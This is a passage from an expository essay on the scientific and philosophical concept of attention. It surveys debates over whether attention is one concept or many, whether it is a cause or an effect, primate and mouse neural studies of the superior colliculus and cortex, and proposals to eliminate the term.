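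This last point is weak, because people often follow rules that they cannot state. English speakers say "a big red car" and not "a red big car", and most of them could not explain why. Psychologists could likewise use "attention" consistently without being able to explain how they use it.

Wu gives some reason to think that psychologists use one concept of attention. Wu once organised a group of psychologists and neuroscientists to discuss what attention is, and the general view was that they would not manage to define it. But Wu finds a shared assumption in the experiments that such scientists run. In tasks that involve searching for a target, responding to cues or tracking objects, researchers assume that someone who selects the target to do the task is attending to it. They make the same assumption when they record from single neurons. A neuron may respond more strongly at some times than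 at others, and researchers connect this with attention because the animal needed to select the stimulus for its task.

So scientists can share an unstated assumption about attention, but this falls short of a general concept. All of Wu's examples involve selecting a target, which leaves out alertness, and the assumption is only that such selection is *enough* for attention. Wu accepts that it is harder to show that attention always involves such selection.

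An extra concept, shared by all three cases, would also be worth having if it explained something. It could explain why Posner and Petersen called all three of their networks attention networks. The pluralist has to explain this some other way, perhaps by history or by overlapping similarities. Unless one of these explanations is clearly better, counting concepts will not settle the question. The monist's main difficulty is that no one has stated a concept that fits all three cases and excludes everything else.

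### The comparison with species

Taylor's objection about usefulness is more serious. The concept of executive attention is useful because it picks out the ability to resolve conflict. A general concept of attention could not pick out that ability, because it would have to leave out whatever distinguishes one variety from another. A psychologist who wanted to make a claim about all the varieties could list them instead.

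The model here is biology, where different concepts of species are based on ancestry, interbreeding, DNA or ecological niche. Taylor suggests that "a group of organisms" might cover all of these. But it would be too vague to replace any of them, and it would not let biologists do anything they couldn't already do with the specific concepts.

"A group of organisms" is an unfair example, though. It applies to a herd of cows and to all the animals in a zoo, so it fails Taylor's own requirement that a general concept cover the right cases and nothing else. A better candidate would be a lineage of populations that evolves separately from other lineages. This concept is general, but it still explains why biologists care about ancestry, DNA and interbreeding, since they all help to show whether two lineages have separated. A general concept of attention that explained as much would be worth having,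 but the comparison with species does not show whether there is one.

A list alone, unlike a general concept, also gives psychologists no basis for classifying new cases. To decide whether a cue that points to a remembered item, or a bee that ignores one flower for another, belongs with the cases already listed, they need some idea of what those cases have in common. The broad idea of affective appraisal was useful in a similar way in the research on lambs. Taylor has since argued that a general notion of attention, too, can give scientists some loose guidance.

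In a Nijmegen master's thesis, *Attention as a Scientific Cognitive Concept*, Kuipers (2021) defends monism against Taylor and proposes a more definite use for the general concept. Kuipers takes Wu's concept to consist of subconcepts based on how researchers measure attention. Keeping these apart is meant to stop people from misinterpreting a result or generalising it too far. The aim is sensible, but a list of clearly labelled measures might achieve it just as well.

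### Family resemblance

Taylor reports that the psychologist John Duncan considers "attention" a family resemblance term, which would explain why psychologists use the word for all these things even if there is no general concept. The idea of family resemblance comes from Ludwig Wittgenstein, who applied it to language, and Taylor applies it to attention in the thesis. Many concepts of attention involve selection, and several involve purposeful action or access to information. Some concern the joining of features, such as colour and shape, into a single object. No characteristic belongs to all concepts of attention and only to them.

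Duncan (2006), in *Brain mechanisms of attention*, describes the varieties of attention as "to some extent separate yet working together". In the visual system, objects compete for processing, and the competition favours those that matter for the task. Duncan suggests that many brain systems and kinds of thinking involve similar competition. If so, the varieties of attention may have competition in common, though it may be too widespread to define attention.

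Resemblances are also easy to find. Working memory resembles executive attention because both involve control, so it would be hard to explain by resemblance alone why working memory is not attention. This does not worry Taylor, who regards the choice of which concepts to call "attention concepts" as more or less a verbal matter.

Family resemblance may not support pluralism. In Wittgenstein's best-known example, chess, football and patience share no defining feature, yet most people seem to have one concept of a game. If the concept of attention works the same way, monists are wrong to look for necessary and sufficient conditions, but psychologists might still have one loose concept rather than several. Duncan's view is therefore as much an alternative to Taylor's as a version of it.

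### The dispute between Prinz and Kentridge

Whether psychologists have several concepts of attention or disagree about one matters for interpreting GY's results. Jesse Prinz denies that GY attended to the disc, however much the cue helped him. De Brigard and Prinz (2010), in *Attention and consciousness*, hold that attention is what makes information from the senses available to working memory. Prinz counts information as available only if the person could report it, and GY could not report the disc. By Kentridge's standard, GY did attend to the disc, because the cue gave it an advantage in processing.

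Taylor concludes that the disagreement is about the meaning of "attention". Researchers find out whether people are aware of something mainly by asking them. If attention requires the ability to report, then anyone who truthfully answers "no" was not attending, and experiments of this kind can never produce a case of attention without awareness. Taylor compares this to chemistry, which has more than one concept of an acid. A Brønsted–Lowry acid gives up a proton, while a Lewis acid accepts a pair of electrons. Once chemists know which definitions a substance fits, there is no further question about whether it is *really* an acid.

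De Brigard and Prinz would not accept this account of what they are doing. They warn against definitions that settle such questions in advance. They treat "attention" as the name of a natural kind, whose nature scientists have to discover, and they start from examples such as tracking an object, scanning a scene and remaining vigilant. They then propose that availability to working memory is what many, perhaps all, of these examples have in common. On this view, they and Kentridge have competing theories of the same thing.

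They also suggest a testable explanation of GY's results, that the cue directed his attention to a *place*. This could have made him better at detecting anything that appeared there, or readier to respond to it, without his attending to the disc itself.

Kentridge, Nijboer and Heywood (2008), in *Attended but unseen*, looked for the same effect in four people with ordinary vision. An arrow pointed to one of two places. A red disc then appeared briefly at one place and a green disc at the other. Two rings followed, both red or both green, and made the discs invisible. The participants reported the colour of the rings, and they were faster when the arrow had pointed to the disc of that colour. The arrow must therefore have affected how they processed the colours of discs they did not see. In a later test of 1,400 trials each, they did no better than chance at telling which of two sequences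 had contained discs. De Brigard and Prinz reply, as before, that the arrow drew attention only to a place.

Mole, too, once thought that GY might be attending to places and not to objects. *Attention to Unseen Objects* (Mole 2014) explains how an experiment by Liam Norman, Heywood and Kentridge (2013) changed Mole's mind. Participants looked at a grid of striped patches, in which the direction of the stripes marked out two rectangles. The stripes changed direction every 30 milliseconds, which blurred the patches and made the rectangles invisible. A white disc appeared as a cue, followed by a red or green disc whose colour the participants had to report. They responded faster when both discs fell within the same rectangle than when the discs fell in different ones, even though the discs were equally far apart. If the cue had drawn attention only to its own location, the rectangles should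 have made no difference.

This is hard to explain by attention to places alone. De Brigard and Prinz could still say that an unseen rectangle directs attention to a region of the same shape without itself becoming available to working memory. They said something similar about an earlier experiment, in which invisible pictures of nudes attracted attention. But the two sides would then agree that the rectangle affects what people process and that people cannot report it. Any remaining dispute over whether this was attention to the rectangle would be about the word "attention", unless the cases that De Brigard and Prinz start from share a mechanism. If they do, scientists could investigate whether the same mechanism was at work here, and Prinz and Kentridge would disagree about the brain as well as the word.

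## Is attention a cause of behaviour or only an effect?

Kentridge and colleagues concluded that attention made GY faster at responding to a disc he could not see, which treats attention as a cause of his behaviour. In a 1986 review, the psychologists William Johnston and Veronica Dark divided theories of attention into those that treat it as a cause and those that treat it as an effect. In cause theories, attention is a mechanism that does the selecting, such as Broadbent's filter or a mental spotlight. In effect theories, perception, memory and learning together do the selecting, and "attention" is a name for the result.

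Moray found that people sometimes notice their own name in the ear they are ignoring. A cause theorist might say that the name attracted attention, which then made the listener aware of it. An effect theorist might say that people have heard their own name so often that they recognise it even from a weak signal, and that attention has no further causal role once they have recognised it.

Johnston and Dark were sympathetic to effect theories. They complained that cause theories are often vague and rely on a homunculus, a little person in the head who decides where to direct attention. The theorist would then have to explain how the homunculus decides.

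Allport reached a similar conclusion in 1993 with a different argument. He found that the brain controls attention in many largely separable ways, and inferred that no single mechanism could be responsible for everything psychologists call attentional. He therefore denied that attention exists "qua causal mechanism". His argument still allows for many mechanisms that each do some of the selecting.

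### Anderson's charge of circularity

Anderson (2011), in *There is no such thing as attention*, argues that attention never causes anything. He thinks psychologists have reified attention, that is, mistaken an abstract description for a thing with powers of its own. "Love conquers all" also treats an abstraction as having powers, but few people read it literally, whereas neuroscientists who write that attention increases the sensitivity of neurons do mean it literally.

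Treating attention as a thing leads to circular explanations. Suppose a woman in a spatial cueing experiment responds 30 milliseconds faster after a valid cue. We explain her speed by saying that she was attending to the place where the target appeared, but our evidence that she was attending to it is that she was faster. Anderson suggests deleting the word "attention" from such explanations to see whether anything is lost. Here, "the cue made her faster" covers everything the experimenters found.

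Anderson applies the criticism to his own work. In 2008 he and a colleague recorded from neurons in monkeys' temporal lobes and found that the neurons fired more when a target appeared at a likely time than at an unlikely one. He described this as an effect of attention to time, but they had varied only the delay before the target and how well a cue predicted that delay. He says that calling it an effect of probability instead would have given him a clear, testable prediction that firing should change in proportion to how well the cue predicts the delay.

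The circle can be avoided, though. A doctor who infers a virus from a fever explains little by then attributing the fever to the virus, but the diagnosis also predicts which tests will be positive and who else will fall ill. Similarly, a psychologist could infer from a woman's reaction times that she is attending to a place, and predict that she will also detect fainter targets there and remember them better. If she does, the hypothesis that she was attending explains more than the reaction times that suggested it. Anderson could still ask whether the cue alone would have predicted all this.

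### Cueing explained by probabilities

Anderson proposes replacing the concept of attention with Bayesian decision theory, which describes how to choose an action under uncertainty. The choice depends on how probable each possibility was beforehand, how probable the evidence would be if each possibility were true, and what each action would gain or lose. Experimenters already control all three through cues, the clarity of the display and rewards.

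Consider a version of spatial cueing in which people report whether the target is on the left or the right, and the cue is valid on four trials in five. Bayes' rule says that

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

Suppose that a target appears on the left, and that people answer "left" once the odds in favour of left reach 8 to 1. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the target is on the left than if it is on the right. After a cue to the left, the odds start at 4 to 1, so a likelihood ratio of 2 is enough. After an uninformative cue, they start at 1 to 1, and the ratio has to reach 8. After a cue to the right, they start at 1 to 4, and the ratio has to reach 32. If evidence builds up over time, people will be fastest after a valid cue and slowest after an invalid one, so Posner's result can be derived without referring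 to attention.

The approach has had some success. In 1977, Shaw and Shaw had people search for a letter that was more likely to appear in some places than in others. Three of the four people detected letters in each place about as well as they would have by dividing their search resources optimally. In 2007, Milstein and Dorris varied both the probability of a target and the reward for looking at it. Probability and reward together were a better predictor of how quickly people moved their eyes than either was alone. People were also more likely to look at a distractor by mistake when it appeared near a probable and valuable target.

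But a defender of attention could say that "search resources" is just another name for attention. Also, as Anderson himself notes, a cue in the centre of the screen can work even when it doesn't predict where the target will be. The odds should then stay at 1 to 1, and the cue should make no difference. A Bayesian could reply that people have learned outside the laboratory that arrows are informative. This is plausible, but unless someone measures those expectations separately, the Bayesian explanation is as circular as the one it was meant to replace.

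Anderson recognises this danger and proposes to solve it by defining such quantities independently of the behaviour they are supposed to explain. In 2009, Itti and Baldi did this for surprise, which they measured by how much something changes an observer's probabilities. They found that people tend to look where this measure is high.

### Competition between neurons

Robert Desimone and John Duncan proposed their theory of biased competition in 1995, partly to explain recordings from monkeys' V4, an area of the visual cortex. Each neuron there responds to objects in one region of the visual field, its receptive field. A neuron might fire 60 times a second when its receptive field contains only a red bar and 10 times a second when it contains only a green one. With both bars present, it fires at a rate in between, perhaps 35. If the monkey's task concerns the red bar, the rate rises to nearly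 60, and if it concerns the green bar, the rate falls to nearly 10. In both cases the neuron responds almost as if the irrelevant bar were absent.

In Desimone and Duncan's theory, the two bars compete for the neuron's response, and the task biases the competition. *Attention is complex*, a reply to Krauzlis, traces the idea of attention as an effect to this theory, because attention is simply what happens when one competitor wins, with no need for a separate selector to choose the winner.

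Anderson regards biased competition as a good summary of the data but not as a causal theory, because it leaves the source of the bias unexplained. Saying that relevant objects have an advantage is again circular if researchers identify the relevant object by seeing which one wins. Computer models can have a similar gap. Miconi and VanRullen (2016), in *A Feedback Model of Attention Explains the Diverse Effects of Attention*, reproduced many changes in neurons' responses by combining feedback from higher visual areas with inhibition between neighbouring neurons. But their model starts with an "attentional modulation" that has already reached the higher areas, and a theory of attention would need to explain where that signal comes from.

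Experimenters can escape the circle by controlling relevance themselves. Wang, Quaia and colleagues (2026), in *Neuronal Features of Visual Attention in the Mouse Superior Colliculus*, showed three groups of mice the same striped patches but rewarded each group under different rules. Some mice had to detect a change in a patch, while for others the patches mattered less or not at all. In the deeper layers of the superior colliculus, a structure in the midbrain, neurons responded to the appearance of a patch only in mice that had learned that the patches mattered. The neurons' bias towards the cued patch was also stronger in mice for which that patch mattered more. Here the bias had an identifiable cause, the animals' history of reward.

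### Silencing the superior colliculus

The superior colliculus contains a map of visual space and helps to control eye movements. Researchers can temporarily silence part of the map by injecting a drug, which affects the matching part of the visual field. *Superior Colliculus and Visual Spatial Attention* (Krauzlis, Lovejoy and Zénon, 2013) describes several such experiments on monkeys. In one, the animals had to follow one of two moving objects with their eyes. When the object they were meant to follow started in the affected region, they chose it on 15 per cent of trials, down from 66 per cent before the injection. When the other object started there, correct choices rose from 71 to 96 per cent.

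In 2010, Lovejoy and Krauzlis had monkeys report the direction of motion in a cued patch of dots and ignore another patch. When the cued patch was in the affected region, the monkeys tended to report the direction of the other one. They did this even when they responded by pressing a button, so the problem wasn't only in moving their eyes. With only one patch on the screen they did almost as well as before, so they could still see the motion, but they had mostly lost the ability to use the right patch when there were two.

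In a 2012 experiment, Zénon and Krauzlis tested whether the visual cortex had also stopped favouring the cued patch. A coloured cue briefly marked one of two patches of dots. After the dots had moved for 0.8 to 4.3 seconds, one patch changed direction, and the monkey had to press a button if it was the cued one. The researchers recorded from MT and MST, two areas of the visual cortex that process motion, before and during the silencing.

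While part of the colliculus was silent, the monkeys were much worse at detecting changes in a cued patch in the affected part of the visual field. But the responses of neurons in MT and MST depended as strongly as before on which patch was cued, and the neurons still responded to the change of direction. Anyone who saw only the recordings would have concluded that the monkeys were attending normally.

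The experiment shows that these changes in the visual cortex are not enough for successful selection, though they may still be necessary. The colliculus is one cause of attention in the brain, since silencing it disrupts selection.

In "Attention as an effect not a cause" (2014), Krauzlis and three colleagues proposed more broadly that attention is a by-product of decision-making in circuits centred on the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. To decide what to do, an animal has to estimate what situation it is in, and each estimate gives some inputs more weight than others. For example, a driver about to turn across a busy road gives great weight to oncoming cars and hardly any to shop windows. On this account, the driver seems to filter out the shop windows only because they are irrelevant to the decision, and no actual filter is involved.

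Guarino (2018), in *Krauzlis' Strange Inversion of Reasoning*, defends this as a way of explaining selection without a homunculus. But the account still requires control. *Attention is complex* points out that Krauzlis and colleagues give the prefrontal cortex a role in supplying additional inputs to the basal ganglia. If those inputs help determine which estimate wins, a cause theorist could say that they are attention.

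### Evidence that the cortex matters

The main evidence on the other side comes from experiments that stimulate the cortex. In 2003, Tirin Moore and Katherine Armstrong passed a weak current through monkeys' frontal eye field, an area at the front of the brain that helps direct gaze. The current was too weak to move the eyes, but it strengthened the responses of V4 neurons to objects at the place where a stronger current would have directed the eyes. Moore and Mazyar Fallah had already found that such stimulation also improves performance at that place. A signal from one part of the brain can therefore cause both the change in the visual cortex and the change in behaviour.

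*Microstimulation of visual area V4 improves visual stimulus detection* reports that stimulating V4 directly also improved detection of a target, by 30 per cent, but only when the stimulation began at least 200 milliseconds before the target appeared. The paper cites earlier studies in which damage to V4 impaired attention. So activity in the visual cortex does affect behaviour, even though Zénon and Krauzlis found that normal changes there were not enough on their own.

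*Common and distinct neural mechanisms of attention* (Xia, Chen and colleagues, 2024) concludes that when animals pay attention in pursuit of a goal, the changes in their visual cortex depend on the frontal eye field and not on the superior colliculus. Both areas matter for performance, however. For *Comparing frontal eye field and superior colliculus contributions to covert spatial attention* (2018), Bollimunta, Bogadhi and Krauzlis silenced each area in turn and judged the strength of the silencing by how much it changed eye movements. To impair attention, silencing the frontal eye field had to change eye movements twice as much as silencing the colliculus did.

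These results count against the idea that changes in the cortex are idle by-products, but they don't show that attention is a cause. Moore and Armstrong's current replaced whatever normally activates the frontal eye field, such as the animal's goals, and an effect theorist would use those normal causes to explain selection. A cause theorist also can't simply identify attention with the signal from the frontal eye field, because Krauzlis and colleagues report that weak stimulation of the colliculus improves the detection of changes almost exactly as a spatial cue does. The review *Visual attention* finds that more than one part of the visual system does the focusing.

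### Experiments on the colliculus since 2012

Later experiments confirmed that the colliculus is needed for selection and narrowed down when it is needed. Katz, Bohlen and colleagues (2025), in *Optogenetic Manipulation of Covert Attention in the Nonhuman Primate*, used light to suppress neurons in the colliculus only around the moment a patch changed. Monkeys missed more changes at the location those neurons represent, but not elsewhere or when there was only one patch.

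But the colliculus and the cortex are less separate than the 2012 result suggested. *Effects of inactivating primate superior colliculus on frontal eye field neurons* (Katz and Krauzlis, 2025) found that neurons in the frontal eye field responded more strongly in blocks where monkeys had to respond to changes in patches of moving dots than in blocks where they had to ignore them, and that silencing the colliculus reduced this difference. *Attention-related LFP power in macaque FEF and fSTS* (Folkert, Katz and Krauzlis, 2026) found that the silencing also roughly halved the effect of attention on electrical rhythms in the frontal eye field. In an area of the temporal lobe, it clearly affected the firing of neurons but hardly affected the rhythms. *Attention-related modulation of caudate neurons depends on superior colliculus activity* found a similar dependence in part of the basal ganglia,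 as one would expect from the 2014 proposal.

Krauzlis and colleagues argued in 2013 that the colliculus was unlikely to work through the frontal eye field, because any change there should have fed back to the visual cortex, where Zénon and Krauzlis had found none. But silencing the colliculus now seems to affect the frontal eye field after all, which makes the lack of change in the visual cortex harder to explain. Perhaps the remaining signal is strong enough to keep the visual cortex working as usual. The tasks also differed. The earlier one compared a cued patch with an uncued one, while the later ones compared attending to both patches with ignoring both.

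The colliculus also depends on the cortex. Katz, Yu and Krauzlis (2026), in *Visual activity in primate superior colliculus requires geniculostriate input*, silenced the relay that carries signals from the eyes to the visual cortex. Neurons in the colliculus almost stopped responding to visual stimuli, even though the colliculus also receives signals directly from the eyes. So the visual cortex affects the colliculus, which affects the frontal eye field, which affects the visual cortex. Activity in each part of this loop is both a cause and an effect of activity in the others. Krauzlis (2025), in *Interactions between cortical and subcortical circuits for visual attention*, now allows that attention may alter early visual processing as well as later stages.

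### Effects that have effects

Even if attention is an effect, it could also be a cause. An infection causes a fever, for example, and the fever makes people sweat. To show that attention is *only* an effect, Anderson would need to show that nothing further depends on it.

Research on choice offers one way to test whether attention causes behaviour. People tend to choose the option they look at longer, and in 2010 Ian Krajbich and colleagues proposed that looking at an option multiplies its value in the decision. But people might also look longer at an option because they have already settled on it. *Behavioral Signatures of Post-Decisional Attention in Preferential Choice* (Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen, 2026) tested two predictions of the causal model. If looking multiplies value by, say, 1.3, it adds 3 points to a snack worth 10 but only 0.6 to one worth 2. The last look before a choice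 should therefore predict the choice better when both options are valuable. And when people choose against their stated preferences, they should have looked especially long at what they chose, since something must have outweighed the preference. Because such predictions can turn out to be false, calling attention a cause is not always circular.

Everyday explanations can avoid the circularity in the same way. If a driver crashed because he was attending to his phone, a half-written message can be evidence of his attention that doesn't depend on the crash. Anderson's argument is much stronger against using attention to explain the results from which psychologists infer it than against using it to explain anything else.

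Attention could be an effect and still be real, just as a rainbow is real even though no rainbow mechanism produces it. At the Vision Sciences Society's *Attention* symposium (2024), Wu argued that attention exists as something to be explained, but is not a neural mechanism that does the explaining. Anderson took a surprisingly similar position there, saying that calling something "attention" means it needs explaining, not that anyone has explained it.

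Researchers still disagree about whether the word "attention" is worth keeping. In *No one knows what attention is*, Hommel, Chapman and colleagues (2019) argue for dropping it, partly because some psychologists use it for the mind's limited capacity and others for the means of coping with that limit, so the same word names both the problem and the solution. But psychologists could instead keep the word for one of these meanings.

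### One effect, several causes

If "attention" names an effect, different mechanisms could produce it. *Orientation Probability and Spatial Exogenous Cuing Improve Perceptual Precision and Response Speed*, a study from Anderson's laboratory, compared two ways of helping people perceive a stimulus. One was a flash where the stimulus would appear, and the other was making some orientations more common than others. Both made people faster and more precise, but the effects were independent, which suggests that different mechanisms produced them. The researchers think that frequent orientations change how neurons are tuned. They were willing to call both effects attentional, provided this did not imply a common cause.

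Xia and colleagues describe how a mouse's vision changes when it runs. Neurons in its visual cortex respond more strongly to what it sees, and it gets better at detecting things. These changes resemble those that attention produces in monkeys, and Xia and colleagues think it may be reasonable to count them as a form of attention. But the changes come partly from a region of the brainstem that controls walking and running. Stimulating this region changes the visual cortex even when the stimulation is too weak to make the mouse move.

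An effect theorist can be a monist about the *concept* of attention, because one definition can cover an effect that has many causes. But they will find it harder to hold that attention is a natural kind in Boyd's sense, which requires a common mechanism. If a cue, a common orientation and a run on a wheel improve vision in different ways, learning how one works may tell us little about the others. Attention could still be a kind if the causes converge on a shared process, such as competition between neurons, before they affect behaviour. But that kind would still leave out alertness, which need not involve selection.

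## Should scientists stop using the word "attention"?

Psychologists who agree that attention exists can still disagree about whether to keep the word. The best-known case for dropping it comes from Hommel and colleagues. They object, among other things, that the word is used both for what needs explaining and for what does the explaining, which they call the explanandum and the explanans.

Another complaint is that the word has too many meanings. Textbooks and websites use it for concentrating on one event, ignoring misleading information, taking in irrelevant information involuntarily, joining the features of an object, searching for a target, doing several tasks at once, prioritizing one goal over another, and staying ready for something that might happen. Hommel and colleagues think it very unlikely that one set of mechanisms does all these things, and they know of no theory that comes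 close to explaining them all.

They also think that the word leads scientists to separate things that belong together. Their main example is the posterior parietal cortex, near the back of the brain. The activity of neurons there reflects where an animal is attending, and people with damage to the area often ignore one side of space. But the same neurons respond differently to the same stimulus depending on which movement the animal is about to make. Neuroscientists have therefore argued for decades over whether the area serves attention or intention, the plan to make a particular movement.

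Hommel and colleagues doubt that either side can win, because planning a movement changes what people perceive. Just before people move their eyes to a place, they get better at telling apart the things that appear there. Preparing to grasp something helps people detect an object of an unusual size, while preparing to point helps them detect one in an unusual place. A reaching hand also often veers towards or away from other objects on the way to its target, which it shouldn't do if people finished selecting the target before they planned the movement.

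Hommel and colleagues think better definitions have not helped. Psychologists used to distinguish attention that follows a person's goals from attention that a conspicuous stimulus attracts. In 2012, Edward Awh and colleagues added a third influence, selection history, because people tend to select what they have selected or been rewarded for selecting before. Hommel and colleagues call this a patch. A lifetime of grasping probably explains why people about to grasp an object favour its shape over its colour, so selection history is already part of how goals work. Rewards also have several effects. In one experiment on rapid reaching, people leaned towards targets that earned a reward 100 milliseconds sooner than they leaned away from targets that carried a penalty.

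### How selection evolved

Hommel and colleagues want to replace this "analytic" approach, which starts by defining attention and dividing it into parts, with a "synthetic" one. Researchers would start with mechanisms they already understand and see how much of what psychologists call attention those mechanisms would produce. To find suitable mechanisms, Hommel and colleagues look at how the brain evolved.

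More than 500 million years ago, our ancestors had a single light-sensitive patch. It sent signals to the tectum, a structure in the midbrain, which sent signals to the spinal cord to make the animal flee. Later the patch split into two eyes. Each eye connected to the opposite side of the tectum, and each side of the tectum connected to its own side of the spinal cord, so a shadow on the left made the animal turn right, away from a possible predator. As the eyes developed lenses and retinas, the tectum developed a matching map of space, with an escape direction for each place where a threat might appear.

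Lampreys, jawless fish whose ancestors separated from ours about 550 million years ago, still have such a map. They have a second map, nearer the front of the tectum, which covers the space ahead. It connects mostly to the opposite side of the spinal cord, so it turns the animal *towards* things.

Fleeing and approaching require different responses to a pair of objects. If there are predators ahead on the left and on the right, an animal can average the two escape directions and swim straight back. But if there is food in both places, an animal that averages the two directions will swim between them and miss both, so it has to choose one. The circuit for approach could do this if the neurons for each direction inhibited the others until only one direction was left. Hommel and colleagues think this is literally the withdrawal from other things that James described. In mammals, the tectum is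 called the superior colliculus, and monkeys need it to respond to the correct patch of dots.

Early mammals, about 300 million years ago, had circuits linking the frontal and parietal cortex. One group controlled walking and running, another controlled the head and mouth, and each represented the part of space its actions required. Primates have many more, including separate circuits for reaching, grasping and directing the gaze. In each, possible targets compete until one wins. Primates also rely heavily on the fovea, the small central part of the retina that detects fine detail, so choosing where to look became part of choosing which fruit to reach for or which branch to hold. The gaze circuit therefore took on much of the role psychologists assign to selective attention.

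On this account, the posterior parietal cortex controls action, and selection is one of the results. A researcher who trains a monkey to do one isolated part of its natural behaviour will see activity that looks like attention, intention or decision-making, depending on what the experiment varies. That activity does not show that the brain has a system for any of the three.

Hommel and colleagues want researchers to ask how selection works in each case. For a bright flash, researchers should find out how its brightness leads to faster processing and responses, instead of saying that people pay more attention to it. For a rewarding object, they should explain how the brain links the object to a reward and recalls the link a fraction of a second after the object appears, instead of saying that the object demands attention. The answers could describe either neurons or psychological functions.

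This is a good argument against a dedicated attention system, but a weaker one against the word "attention". At one point, the paper recommends dropping the word only as a label for a specific system. By the end, it suggests that scientists might not need the word even to describe what they want to explain. The evolutionary history supports only the first recommendation. Scientists still talk about hearing, even though two of the bones in our middle ear evolved from the jaw bones of earlier animals.

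The history is also mostly about vision and movement. It may explain why a monkey selects one fruit, but it is less clear how it would explain a student concentrating on a proof, or a listener sitting still and following one voice. Hommel and colleagues acknowledge that similar arguments apply to memory, emotion and perhaps even cognition. Readers who would not give up the word "memory" may suspect that the argument sets too high a standard for psychological terms.

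### Re-entry as a substitute

In 2018 the psychologist Vincent Di Lollo called attention a "sterile" concept and proposed a replacement. Since the 1950s, psychologists have described attention as a filter, a bottleneck or a spotlight. According to Iennaco's *Outline of a Neurophilosophical Exploration of Attention* (2026), Di Lollo objected that these metaphors make people feel they understand attention better than they do, because no one has specified the mechanism that is supposed to do the filtering or illuminating.

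Di Lollo's substitute is iterative re-entry. Signals from the eyes pass through lower visual areas to higher ones, where they produce a rough hypothesis about what is there. Signals then travel back to the lower areas, where the brain can compare the hypothesis with new input from the eyes. The cycle repeats until the two match. The returning signals can also prepare the lower areas for the next step.

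Di Lollo and colleagues had used this idea in 2000 to explain an effect in which a shape appears briefly among several others, with four small dots around it. People usually see the shape if the dots disappear with it, but often miss it if the dots stay on the screen a little longer, even though the dots never touch it. On the re-entry account, by the time the hypothesis "a shape with dots around it" reaches the lower areas, only the dots are still there, so the visual system settles on dots alone.

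Re-entry is much more specific than the spotlight metaphor, and experiments can test it. But it could replace "attention" only as an explanation. If psychologists discovered that re-entry lets people follow one voice, they would still need a word for what these people do, just as doctors who know how an infection raises the body's temperature still need the word "fever". Re-entry also doesn't obviously explain why a sentry stays alert through a quiet night.

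### When should a fragmented concept go?

Anderson (2021), in *Stop Paying Attention to Attention*, makes a more general argument than the earlier complaint about treating attention as a cause. He argues that attention is an example of conceptual fragmentation and that this justifies eliminating the concept. He thinks psychology is prone to this problem because it has so little theory, and suggests category theory, a branch of mathematics about structures and the mappings between them, as a clearer language. A talk at the Vision Sciences Society symposium also applied the idea of fragmentation to attention, and proposed explaining the results of attention experiments through the conditions experimenters already set up, without using the concept of attention.

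The idea of fragmentation comes from the philosophy of science. In *Conceptual fragmentation and the rise of eliminativism*, Taylor and Vickers (2016) say that a concept has fragmented when a term long assumed to have one meaning turns out to have several, none better than the rest, that serve different theoretical purposes. Their examples include species, acid, intelligence, memory and attention. They think concepts fragment because researchers look for a definition, find counterexamples to each one, and then keep several anyway because each is useful. Scientists also stretch old words to cover new phenomena that are similar, but not identical, to those they know.

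Scientists don't need to drop a word just because it covers several concepts. Chemists, for example, have several concepts of an acid and still talk about acids. Taylor and Vickers suggest, as rules of thumb, that the case for dropping a word is stronger the more theoretical roles it has and the more a conclusion depends on what it means.

Taylor and Vickers illustrate both rules with a dispute about classical electrodynamics, the theory of charged particles and fields. Mathias Frisch argued that the theory is inconsistent, and Gordon Belot and others denied it. The two sides agreed almost completely about what the theory includes, but they meant slightly different things by "classical electrodynamics". The theory was inconsistent under Frisch's meaning and consistent under Belot's. Frisch had even stated how he was using the word "theory". Taylor and Vickers conclude that careful definitions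 are not always enough, because readers bring their own assumptions about familiar words.

They recommend *selective* eliminativism, which means dropping a word from the debates where it causes trouble and keeping it elsewhere. They believe that "concept" has fragmented, but they still use the word freely because their argument doesn't depend on its exact meaning.

Attention clearly meets the first condition, since the psychologist William Uttal counted 47 roles for it. Whether it meets the second depends on the debate. The word matters little in the title of a textbook chapter, but it matters a great deal when Prinz and Kentridge disagree about whether GY attended to a disc he could not see. They could say instead that a cue made GY respond faster to the disc, and that he could not report the disc. It would then be easier to see what, if anything, they still disagreed about. In a doctoral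 thesis, Taylor had already argued for abandoning the word in certain contexts, including debates about consciousness.

Researchers who drop the word can no longer ask some of their old questions, such as whether consciousness requires attention. Taylor and Vickers think researchers can replace such questions with better ones that distinguish the different meanings of "attention". De Brigard and Prinz would probably object that this assumes the point in dispute, because they take "attention" to name a single natural kind.

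### The comparison with "concept"

The most developed case for dropping a psychological term concerns the word "concept". In *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, Machery defines a concept, in the sense used in cognitive science, as a body of information in long-term memory that people use by default when they classify things, reason about them or understand words for them. He argues that we usually have at least three such bodies of information about the same thing: a prototype, a set of exemplars and a theory.

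Different experiments bring out different kinds of concept. For example, most people's inferences about a category depend on how typical its members are, but tree experts often reason about trees using what they know about causes. In another study, Machery and a colleague asked people about pairs of sentences such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit". Depending on the pair, between 20 and 80 per cent of people agreed with both sentences. Plausibly, people who agree with both tomato sentences judge one by their theory of tomatoes and the other by their prototype of a tomato.

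Machery thinks that concepts are not a natural kind, but that this alone doesn't mean scientists must drop the word "concept". In many sciences, theoretical terms are mainly meant to pick out natural kinds, so a term that doesn't is a candidate for removal. Scientists should then weigh the benefits of removing it against the drawbacks. According to a passage quoted in *Review of Machery, 'Doing Without Concepts'*, the main benefit of removing "concept" would be to make clear that psychologists still have to describe prototypes, exemplars and theories, and explain how the processes that use them fit together.

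Weiskopf, in *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, replies that the evidence supports pluralism about concepts rather than eliminativism. Taylor and Vickers think both sides are partly right, since the word can confuse some debates and help in others. They would also leave natural kinds out of the argument. Even Machery accepts that a term can be worth keeping when it doesn't name a kind, and a word that causes enough confusion may be worth dropping even if it does name one.

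Machery's proposal to drop "concept" has an advantage over proposals to drop "attention". Psychologists can replace "concept" with "prototype", "exemplar" and "theory", and they already have detailed theories of all three. The obvious replacements for "attention" are less satisfactory. Posner's "executive attention", for instance, covers both flanker and Stroop tasks, although people's scores on the two hardly correlate. The term may therefore also cover several kinds of thing, and psychologists who adopted it could face the same argument again.

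### A patchwork of attention concepts

In a 2023 reply to the eliminativists, Taylor accepts that "attention" has many meanings but argues that its meaning changes systematically from one scientific context to another. Taylor therefore treats attention as a patchwork concept, in which each local meaning is a subconcept and no single one is the correct meaning.

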